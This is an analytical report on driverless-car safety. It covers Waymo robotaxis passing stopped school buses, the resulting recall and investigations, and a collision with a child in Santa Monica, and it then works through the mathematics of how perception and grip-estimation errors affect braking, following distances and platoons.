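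After stopping for a school bus, a car has to stay stopped until the bus folds away its stop sign, whereas at an ordinary stop sign a driver can stop and then drive on. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for the Austin school district, said that Waymo's cars treat the bus like a stop sign and that some don't stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

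Other traffic can hide the signals while the car waits. If the software treats a hidden signal as one that has ended, a passing van is enough to set the car moving. A safer rule is to assume the signal is still on until the cameras clearly show the lights off and the arm folded. Waymo has had a similar problem with police officers directing traffic. According to The Straits Times, one of its two recalls of 19 November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

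### Atlanta, Austin and the August software

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta, facing the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus's red lights were flashing, and it had extended its stop arm and its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. The car stopped, then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove off along its left side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It passed close to students who were getting off the bus.

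NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013. The agency had only one report, but it considered similar earlier incidents highly likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches most of its cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | The Atlanta incident |
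| 17 October | NHTSA opens PE25013 |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a corrective update, car by car |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 violations in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The Austin count reaches 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo's recall filing, describes cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus with its signals on and then set off too early. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on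 to get out of the way.

By this account, the error arose in prediction and planning. The car detected the bus and responded to it, but then wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do, which triggered a rule that took priority over waiting. The Atlanta manoeuvre fits this account because a car waiting at the front corner of a bus could appear to be in its way. Waymo dates the first known event of this type to the same day, but it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and does not mention a full stop, so it may be referring to a different incident.

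After the update, the car no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying still for a signalling bus. This change should work even when the prediction is wrong. Waymo also mentions other improvements to its cars' behaviour around school buses but doesn't describe them.

The August release can't account for every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports that the Atlanta school district counted six cases "since May", and any from May happened before the release. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of such events, which suggests that its cars had sometimes passed stopped buses before the release too. The company also linked only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations. The police may not have issued a citation for each violation, but some violations may have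 had another cause.

Nobody outside Waymo can say whether the software misread lights or stop arms in those other cases. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses, and what part remote staff play in deciding whether to pass one. Waymo's answers are not public. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman writes that he would expect an end-to-end learned system to struggle in rare situations with unusual rules, but he presents this only as a possible cause.

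### The answer from Michigan

The best-documented incident happened after the update. The NTSB describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street is undivided, with two through lanes in each direction, so traffic both ways had to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

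An empty Waymo coming the other way in the left-hand lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

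The NTSB does not explain the software's uncertainty. The first three cars drove between the Waymo and the bus, so they may have briefly hidden the stop arms. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the software did treat the passing cars as evidence that the bus wasn't signalling, it was relying on the behaviour of drivers who were breaking the law.

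It is also unclear what the agent got wrong. The prompt asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "No" could answer either question. The public account doesn't include the images the agent had or how long it looked at them.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote staff at seven companies, raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images over a slow connection. Neither seems likely, because the staff without US licences work overseas and Waymo puts the typical one-way delay for its US centres at about 150 milliseconds. Four cars had already passed the bus while it was signalling, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered, though a frozen or blurred picture might have.

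### What a human answer changes

Waymo's remote staff answer questions sent by the cars but don't steer them. They give advice "which the system can decide to use or reject", according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 agents, based in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

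On 12 January, though, the agent was doing perception. The agent was asked for a label, and the car drove based on the answer, as it would have with a label from its own software. The car waited for the agent's answer, which was wrong, whereas Cruise's remote staff connected too late to keep a car from moving.

Referring uncertain cases to human agents can reduce errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 signalling school buses. The software reads 9,500 of them with high confidence and gets 10 wrong. It has low confidence in the other 500 and would get 50 wrong on its own. If agents answer those 500 questions and get 1% wrong, total errors fall from 60 to 15. Five of the remaining errors come from the agents, and the other ten never reach an agent because the software's confidence was high.

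All seven companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous guidance, but the office considers the January incident a reason to doubt this. The claim is plausible when the car's own sensors can detect the danger, such as a child standing in front of the car when an agent tells it to go. But a car requests help interpreting a signal because its own reading is unreliable, so it has little to check the agent's answer against.

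It could still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Let p be the probability the software gives to active signals before it asks, and let the agent be wrong in a share e of cases, whichever the true answer is. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

p·e / (p·e + (1 − p)(1 − e))

With e at 1 percent and p at 50 percent, the result is 1 percent. But if the software had already put the chance that the bus was signalling at 95 percent, a "No" only lowers it to 16 percent, which is far too high for the car to drive past boarding children. Waymo has not published how its cars weigh an answer, or whether they check the signals again as they get closer.

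The car could also have waited without asking. Children usually board within a minute or so, and then the bus retracts its arms and leaves. A wrong "yes" would have delayed the empty Waymo only briefly. Asking makes more sense when a bus has been standing still for several minutes and may be parked.

Every company refused to tell Markey's office how often its cars request human help, so it is impossible to estimate how many driving decisions depend on a human's answer or how often that answer is wrong. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged together, on whether the combination is safe enough. By that standard, the January violation counts fully against Waymo, even if the software was right to stop and its uncertainty was justified.

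### Whether the software fix worked

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November 2025 that updates were in place, but the district recorded five more violations in the next two weeks. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software. That doesn't explain the later cases. CBS News reported a 20th citation after the company said it had fixed the problem, and the violations in January came about two months after the last car got the update. In one, on 19 January, a car passed an extended stop arm while children were waiting to cross, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarises an article in The Verge.

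The Austin school district recorded 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school up to late November, and five more in roughly five school weeks to mid-January. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven in the later period. If all 19 happened after the August software became widespread in mid-September, the earlier rate was higher and there would have been about ten. The update may have reduced violations, but the counts are too small to tell by how much, and it did not end them.

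In a memo of 20 November, the school district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until its cars obeyed the law. In one recorded violation, a car had driven past a bus "while the student was still in the road", according to the letter quoted in Government Technology. Waymo refused, although it later took its cars off freeways over construction zones in which nobody had been hurt. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed.

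Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that by 17 November the updates had brought the cars to "a level better than human drivers" around stopped school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse, but he does not show the calculation, and his estimate includes the period before the update. The district's figures also suggest that the cars were worse. Cameras on its 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 by mid-January. Waymo's 24 are 0.7 percent of that, so its cars were worse than average if they made up less than 0.7 percent of the traffic that met stopped buses. They probably did, since the whole fleet of about 3,000 was spread over several cities, but a robotaxi also spends far more of the day on the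 road than a private car. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car has encountered, and the answer would settle whether its cars were worse than average.

A human driver who gets a ticket also tends to learn from it. Koopman puts the share of repeat offenders in Austin at 2 percent and thinks a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. NHTSA is investigating whether the recall's remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. That is slightly fewer than the recall covered. NHTSA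 had closed PE25013 earlier the same week, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* on EcoloAuto, a French-language car site.

NHTSA opened the query because "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Austin and Atlanta had reported about 25 cases by late November 2025, and only a handful of later cases are public. Either NHTSA knows of many more later cases, or it left out some of the earlier ones.

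Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. If that is right, something did change, because at one violation a week Austin's cameras would have recorded about 20 in the school weeks between March and November 2026. But a drop that began in the spring is poor evidence that an update installed in November 2025 worked, and Waymo hasn't said what else it changed. Outside Austin, a lack of citations is weaker evidence. Koopman notes that reports in Atlanta depend on someone witnessing the violation.

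### Santa Monica: a child the car did detect

In its recall filing, Waymo pointed out that no collisions had occurred and that the cars' sensors for avoiding people kept working as the cars passed the buses. A car that misjudges a stop arm can still brake for a child, but a child who steps out from behind a large vehicle may appear too late for any sensor to help, which is why traffic has to stop for school buses.

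Eleven days after the incident on East Oltorf Street, a collision in Santa Monica, California, showed the difficulty, although no school bus was involved. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth and ran between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead, into the Waymo's path. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

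In a statement quoted in electrive's *It did brake* (2026), Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB has confirmed the braking and the initial speed but has not published an impact speed or a detection time. If Waymo's account is correct, the perception system worked.

The company also says that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School*. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. With steady braking at 7 m/s², a human would produce that difference by starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later than the software, so the company is claiming only a modest advantage. But the comparison assumes that the human would have started at the same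 speed as the car, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly.

Waymo's own figures show how much that would have mattered. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph covers the same distance as one that stops completely from a speed u, where

u² = 17² − 6² = 253

This gives a u of about 16 mph. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph when she appeared, with the same distance, reaction time and braking, it would have stopped before reaching her. The 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact, a distance the car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The limit beyond the zone was 25 mph, so the car was well under the limit when it began to brake.

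In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA says there were several double-parked vehicles and the girl ran out from behind one, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. In either case, the car was passing a row of vehicles that could hide a child. Santa Monica police said she crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), but children often do that outside a school. NHTSA is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, whether this one kept to the posted limits, and what it did after the impact.

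## Calculating how a perception error changes the car's motion

According to Waymo's figures, its car in Santa Monica would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling about 1 mph slower. Similarly, the car's speed and the size of a perception error are often enough to calculate how many metres of braking distance the car loses, or how fast it will still be going when it hits something.

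Many perception errors never change the car's motion. A survey by Zhang and colleagues uses graphs to show how errors can spread. Each point is an error in one module, and each arrow is labeled with the condition for it to cause the next error. An error in one sensor passes through fusion only if that sensor outweighs the others. It must affect several frames (single camera images or lidar sweeps) to disrupt tracking, and practically every frame to disrupt prediction. Whether it then affects the planner depends on the scene, and it leads to hard braking or a collision only if it ends up close to the car. Experts drew the graphs by hand and attached no probabilities or distances to the arrows, so the graphs show how errors can spread but not how often they do.

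### Missed detections

A tracker usually waits for several detections before it accepts an object, because false detections often last only one frame. Take a tracker that needs three detections in a row and a detector that runs at 10 frames a second. Each miss sets the count back to zero. If the detector finds the object in each frame with probability p, regardless of what happened in the frame before, the average wait in frames is

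N = (1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p))

| Chance of detection in each frame | Average wait | Distance covered at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 frames (0.3 s) | 6 m |
| 90% | 3.7 frames (0.37 s) | 7.4 m |
| 70% | 6.4 frames (0.64 s) | 13 m |
| 50% | 14 frames (1.4 s) | 28 m |

A detector whose detection rate drops from 90 to 50 percent still finds more than half as many objects per frame as before, but the average wait almost quadruples. Some waits are longer than that average. At 50 percent, about one in five lasts more than two seconds, in which the car travels more than 40 metres.

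A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² must start braking within 0.57 seconds to stop before it reaches the person who steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. That allows five full frames. The tracker confirms the person within those frames 87 percent of the time if p is 90 percent, but only 25 percent of the time if p is 50 percent. Even these odds assume that prediction, planning and the brakes take almost no time.

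Engineers could let the tracker confirm an object after two detections, which would cut the wait from 14 frames to 6 but also confirm more phantom objects. If a random false detection turns up at the same spot in 1 percent of frames, a tracker that needs three in a row will confirm a phantom object there about every 28 hours, compared with about every 17 minutes for a tracker that needs only two.

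These figures assume that misses in different frames are independent, but real misses tend to cluster because whatever hid the object in one frame, such as a parked van or glare, is usually still there a tenth of a second later in the next. A Markov chain can represent this by making the chance of a miss depend on whether the detector also missed the object in the previous frame. The table compares two detectors that both find an object in 90 percent of frames.

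| | Independent misses | Misses lasting 1 second on average |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for three in a row | 3.7 frames | 4.3 frames |
| Chance of waiting longer than 1 second | 0.5% | 6% |
| Chance of no detection at all in the first second | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 26 |

The average waits are close, but the second detector is about twelve times as likely to make the car wait more than a second. Clustering is harmful because of these long gaps. At a detection rate of 50 percent, clustering of this length even shortens the average wait, from 14 frames to about 11, because the successes cluster too.

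Long gaps in detection are a problem even for an object the car is already tracking. Suppose the car is following a vehicle at the same speed when that vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², and the car fails to detect it and holds its speed. After T seconds without detections, the distance between them has shrunk by ½ × 7 × T² metres. A single one-second gap shortens the distance by 3.5 metres and leaves a speed difference of 7 m/s. Ten separate gaps of a tenth of a second shorten it by only 0.35 metres in total, provided the car matches the other vehicle's speed after each one.

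### Estimating the grip of the road

A car that overestimates the road's grip can brake too late even if it detects everything ahead of it. The friction coefficient μ is the largest horizontal force a tyre can get from the road, divided by the weight on that tyre. It limits the car's acceleration in any direction to μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². Braking and steering share this limit, so a car that uses all its grip to brake has none left for steering.

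No ordinary sensor measures μ. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, describes how to estimate it from wheel slip, which is the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car:

slip = (Rω − v)/v

where R is the wheel's radius, ω its rate of rotation and v its speed over the road. Software can work out the forces on the tyres from the car's acceleration, wheel speeds, engine torque and steering angle. When a tyre slips heavily, the horizontal force divided by the weight on it gives μ. In gentle driving, the same ratio gives only a lower limit. A car that brakes at 1 m/s² shows that μ is at least 0.1, which fits anything from ice to dry asphalt.

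Some methods try to infer the road surface at low slip from how steeply the force rises as slip increases. Ojala notes that this slope is noisy and doesn't always match the friction coefficient. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) write in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* that slip is also too small for production sensors while a car is cruising. At 20 m/s, for example, a slip of 0.1% is a speed difference of 2 cm/s.

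Hariharan and his co-authors, from the tyre maker Goodyear and the University of Illinois, trained models to find the pattern in wheel speeds, torques and accelerations instead. They used about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp roads and 10 on snow or ice. Their better model recognised 92 percent of the slippery samples and 98 percent of the others. But the samples overlapped in time, so nearly identical data may have been used in both training and testing, as the paper acknowledges. The team also left out wet roads, partly because it could not measure the depth of the water. The software averages its results to keep the output steady. This delays a warning by about three seconds, or 60 metres at 20 m/s, so a car could cross an icy bridge before the warning appears.

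A camera can assess the road before the wheels reach it. The software usually assigns the surface a class, such as dry, wet or snowy, and each class has a typical μ. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on about 22,000 images from roadside cameras in New York State. With six classes, it was correct in 81.5 percent of cases on cameras not used in its training. *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (Ojala and Alamikkotervo, 2024) describes a network trained to predict friction directly, using Finnish roadside cameras and optical friction sensors. These results may not hold for a camera behind a windscreen, which moves and views the road from a low angle. Clear ice can also look much like a wet road.

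Cars could also warn each other by sharing maps of road friction. Ojala's method builds such a map after a drive has ended by picking out the moments of heavy slip and filling in the friction between them. It beat common real-time methods in a simulation. A map like this requires an earlier car to have reached the limit of its grip at the same spot, and it goes out of date when the weather changes.

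### What a wrong grip estimate costs

A car braking at the limit of grip from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg). On a flat curve of radius R, its highest possible speed is √(μgR). The table uses rounded values of μ. The wet value is pessimistic, as for worn tyres, and good tyres on a thin film of water grip better.

| Road | μ | Braking distance from 20 m/s | Highest speed on a curve of 100 m radius |
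|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 25 m | 28 m/s (101 km/h) |
| Wet | 0.4 | 51 m | 20 m/s (71 km/h) |
| Icy | 0.1 | 204 m | 10 m/s (36 km/h) |

Now suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s plans to stop in 40 metres, using an estimate of 0.8 when μ is really 0.4. The plan requires 5 m/s², comfortably below the 7.8 m/s² that a dry road would allow. The tyres can deliver only 3.9 m/s². After 40 metres, the speed is given by

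v² = 20² − 2 × 3.92 × 40 ≈ 86

so the car arrives at about 9 m/s (33 km/h) instead of standing still. It discovers the error as soon as the tyres start to slide, but by then it is already braking as hard as the road permits. With the right estimate beforehand, it could have approached at 17.7 m/s and stopped in time. A reduction of 8 km/h would have been enough.

In a curve, the same error causes the car to leave its intended path. At 25 m/s on the 100-metre curve, the car needs a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.64. If the road offers only 0.4, the tightest curve the car can follow has a radius of 159 metres. Within 30 metres of entering the bend, the car is about 1.7 metres outside its intended path, roughly half a lane.

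Overestimating grip causes crashes, while underestimating it mostly costs time. Even so, Hariharan and his co-authors write that today's automatic emergency braking assumes a dry road, to avoid false alarms. If such a system waits until the last moment at which a dry-road stop is still possible, the impact speed on a slippery road is

v × √(1 − μ_true/μ_assumed)

If a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking at its dry-road stopping distance, it hits the obstacle at 14 m/s on a wet road and nearly 19 m/s on ice. Real systems may brake somewhat earlier, but a system that always assumed ice would have to start braking about 200 metres from every possible obstacle. Assuming a dry road is understandable in a car with a driver, who can see the snow and slow down, but a driverless car has to judge the conditions itself.

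### Errors in a line of cars

A car's misjudgement of its own grip also affects how closely it can follow another. Two cars are travelling at the same speed v when the one in front brakes to a stop at a deceleration a₁. The one behind starts to brake after a delay τ and manages only a₂, which is no greater than a₁. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of at least

vτ + v²/(2a₂) − v²/(2a₁)

*Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) applies the same worst case to a platoon, a line of automated cars that follow each other closely. It counts a pair of cars as safe only if the rear car can avoid a collision when the front car brakes as hard as it can, and it extends this condition pair by pair to the whole line.

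At 20 m/s with a delay of half a second, two cars with equal grip need a gap of 10 metres, on ice or on a dry road, because their braking distances cancel. If the front car has a μ of 0.8 and the rear car only 0.4, perhaps because of worn tyres or a patch of water, the gap has to be 35 metres. If the rear car wrongly assumes equal grip and stays at 10 metres, it will hit the front car 1.9 seconds after the front car starts braking, while going about 9 m/s faster. Two cars that overestimate the grip by the same amount will therefore not hit each other, but both may hit whatever made the first one brake.

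In a longer line, one car's loss passes to the next. Each car can use the stopping distance of the car ahead plus the gap between them, minus the distance it covers before its own brakes take hold:

Dₙ = Dₙ₋₁ + gap − vτ

If cars travel at 20 m/s with 12-metre gaps and each starts braking one second after the car ahead, each has 8 metres less to stop in than the car ahead. In this example, the first car brakes moderately, at 3 m/s².

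| Car | Distance available | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 66.7 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 1st follower | 58.7 m | 3.4 m/s² |
| 2nd follower | 50.7 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| 3rd follower | 42.7 m | 4.7 m/s² |
| 4th follower | 34.7 m | 5.8 m/s² |
| 5th follower | 26.7 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 6th follower | 18.7 m | 10.7 m/s² |

The sixth following car cannot stop in time on the dry road. On the wet road, the second can only just stop in time and the third will crash.

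With a delay of half a second, each car would instead have 2 metres more to stop in than the one ahead, and the braking would become gentler down the line. Small perception errors can remove this advantage. If one car misses five frames, that car and every car behind it have 10 metres less to stop in. If every car overestimates the distance to the one ahead by 3 metres, the real gaps are 9 metres, and each car has a metre less to stop in than the one ahead.

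A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes backwards and string unstable if it grows (*SSP-DMGTimeNet*, 2026). Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, can make a line string unstable even when its perception works correctly. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018-model cars and concluded that all were string unstable. In a platoon of identical cars, a 6 mph change in speed at the front grew to 25 mph, and the last car's cruise control disengaged. If each car amplified the change by 20 percent, it would grow that much in about eight cars.

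The 2025 review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* describes similar results in later road tests, including one with only two automated cars behind a human driver. The tested cars are several years old, and newer software may do better.

Radio links between cars shorten the delay, since a car can transmit that it is braking before the one behind could detect it. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) kept production cars less than 3 metres apart as they pulled away from traffic lights. They accept that disturbances grow along such a line, so they limit its length. Each car passes on a count of the cars ahead of it, and once the count gets too high, the next car drops back to a larger gap.

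With gaps that small, a rear car with much less grip than the front car can hit it. At 10 m/s, with a gap of 3 metres and a delay of a tenth of a second, the rear car needs about three quarters of the front car's grip to avoid a collision when both brake to a full stop.

Two simulation studies come close to testing this. In *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (2020), each car gets a random maximum deceleration to represent differences in tyres, brakes and road surface. The lead car then brakes as hard as it can, and the simulation counts the collisions behind it. The study presents fewer and less severe collisions as a benefit of radio links.

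*A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) simulates ten cars braking suddenly for a crash ahead while some of their radio messages are lost. A lost message resembles a missed detection, because the car behind has to act on old information. Both studies vary what the cars can do or what information they receive. A car that overestimates its grip is a different problem, because it chooses too small a gap before the braking starts.

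### Replacing perception with a model of its errors

The calculations so far follow one error at a time. In traffic, misses, noise and bias occur together, and the car's response to one error changes the conditions for the next. Engineers can study this with a perception error model, which describes the perceived world as the true world plus an error:

perceived world = W + ε

The engineer specifies how ε behaves, for example how often missed detections begin and how long they last. A simulator can then skip the camera images and pass slightly wrong positions and speeds straight to the planner or controller, so large numbers of trials take little computation.

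Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, used such a model to test adaptive cruise control. A car starts 10 metres behind another and is supposed to settle at a distance of 5 metres. During a miss, the controller gets no usable distance, only a noisy estimate of the difference in speed. Misses last a quarter of a second on average. In the milder setting, they take up 11 percent of the time, and in the harsher one, meant to represent bad weather or poor light, 43 percent. (Both percentages follow from the switching rates in the paper.)

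The team compared four controllers over 500 simulated runs. One follows fixed rules, one learns, and one uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how a driver follows another car. The fourth, the team's own design, ignores distance during a miss and tries to match the other car's speed. All four kept control in the milder setting, where the car ahead held a constant speed. In the harsher setting, the car ahead gently sped up and slowed down, and only the team's controller stayed stable. The others failed, with collisions at around 4 and 7 seconds.

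The car ahead never braked harder than 1 m/s² or went slower than 5 m/s, so its driving was easy to handle and the collisions came from the misses and the noise. Still, the comparison favours the new controller, because the team designed it using the exact miss rates, while the standard ones make no allowance for misses. In a real car, a tracker would also bridge many quarter-second gaps in detection.

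Yan and colleagues' companion paper sorts errors into switching, noise and bias, and adds a constant bias to the model. They ran 200 trials with misses about 40 percent of the time. The intelligent driver model again failed to settle at the right distance, and some of its runs ended in potential collisions. Two controllers designed to handle misses avoided potential collisions, although one converged slowly and produced violent changes of acceleration. The misses lasted only about a thirtieth of a second on average, so even very short misses can disrupt a controller if they occur often enough.

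Both papers also derive a mathematical test for stability, which a simulation alone can't provide. Roughly, the car stays stable if its controller corrects errors faster while perception is good than they build up during misses, allowing for how long each period usually lasts. If the car passes the test, its average squared error stays within a fixed limit. Individual runs can still exceed that limit, so passing doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid collisions.

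The controllers switch to a different response when a detection is missing, so they also need a way to identify missing detections. This is possible when a tracked car suddenly disappears from the list of objects, but not for a pedestrian the software has never detected or a flooded road it has classified as dry.

Any perception error model depends on the data used to build it. Yan and colleagues assume fixed miss rates and acknowledge that real rates change with weather, traffic and light. Rare objects are an even bigger problem. A model fitted to ordinary pedestrians before the Tempe crash would be very unlikely to include a person whose label changes every few tenths of a second.

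### The same failure at different speeds and places

The harm from a missed hazard depends on where the car is at the time. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) divided driving into eight states, based on whether the car is in an intersection or between intersections, whether it is moving faster or slower than 15 m/s, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between these states.

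They then gave the perception system a small chance of missing a hazard at first and detecting it late. When that chance was 1 in 1,000 in every state, the probability of a serious accident after 9,100 hours of driving was 0.1 percent, and that of a minor one was 0.12 percent. When it was 1 in 10,000, both probabilities were about ten times smaller. The team considers even these failure rates very optimistic for current systems.

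When Popov and colleagues allowed failures in only one state at a time, at the same rate, failures at high speed did more harm between intersections than within them, while at low speed the reverse was true. The frequency of braking probably explains much of this. In the recordings, cars went from fast driving to fast braking 2,870 times between intersections but only twice within them. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections, then for fast driving through them.

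That advice fits the team's data and their definition of harm, which covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. They treat accidents below 15 m/s as minor, but the Cruise taxi in San Francisco was going just over 8 m/s when it hit a pedestrian, who suffered serious injuries. A model that included pedestrians might well rank slow city driving higher. The absolute probabilities also depend on how often a late detection ends in a crash, which the team says may be impossible to measure accurately, so the comparison between states is more useful than the probabilities themselves.

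### Why a detector's average score says little about safety

Developers usually rank detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many false ones it reports. The score averages over all objects in a test set, so a missed car 60 metres away on the other side of the road counts as much as one 15 metres ahead.

A detector's average detection rate doesn't show how its misses are spread over time. Suppose one detector misses each pedestrian in a random 10 percent of frames, while another misses 10 percent of pedestrians entirely and detects the rest in every frame. Both have a detection rate of 90 percent, but the first delays the average confirmation by less than a tenth of a second, while the second leaves the car no chance to brake for one pedestrian in ten.

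The direction of an error matters too. The car brakes slightly early if the software places a truck a metre too close, but late if it places the truck a metre too far away. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that a standard score treats both errors the same. They propose a score that also checks whether the estimated outline covers the real object as viewed from the car, and whether the outline's near side is no further away than the object's.

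The comparison used closed-loop simulation, in which the software's decisions move the car and so change what it senses next. The table shows how closely each score tracked the collision rate, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation).

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.70 |
| nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size and speed | 0.81 |
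| The same score combined with the safety check | 0.93 |

mAP accounts for only about half of the variation in collision rates between detectors, while the combined score accounts for about 86 percent.

Other proposals rate errors by their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. It adds up the needless braking over time for a false object but uses the peak braking required for a missed one, since needing to brake harder than the car can, even for a moment, is enough for a crash. *EPSM* (2025) scores errors in detecting objects and lanes together, because a misplaced lane line can make a harmless object look like an obstacle or an obstacle look harmless.

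Complete driving systems show the same gap between test scores and driving. Developers often test a planner in open loop, by comparing its path with the one a human driver took in a recording. The planner never has to live with its own mistakes, so a small drift that would grow on the road costs it almost nothing. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares such results with closed-loop driving scores. The system UniAD had the smallest path error of its group but the second-worst driving score. Across all the systems, the two rankings had a correlation of only −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance. (A perfect match would be −1, because a smaller path error is better.)

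A newer score, based on collisions, progress and other features of the planned path, correlated much better, at 0.90 across eight systems. Open-loop tests can therefore be informative if they measure the right things, although eight systems is a small sample and some still ranked differently between the two rankings.

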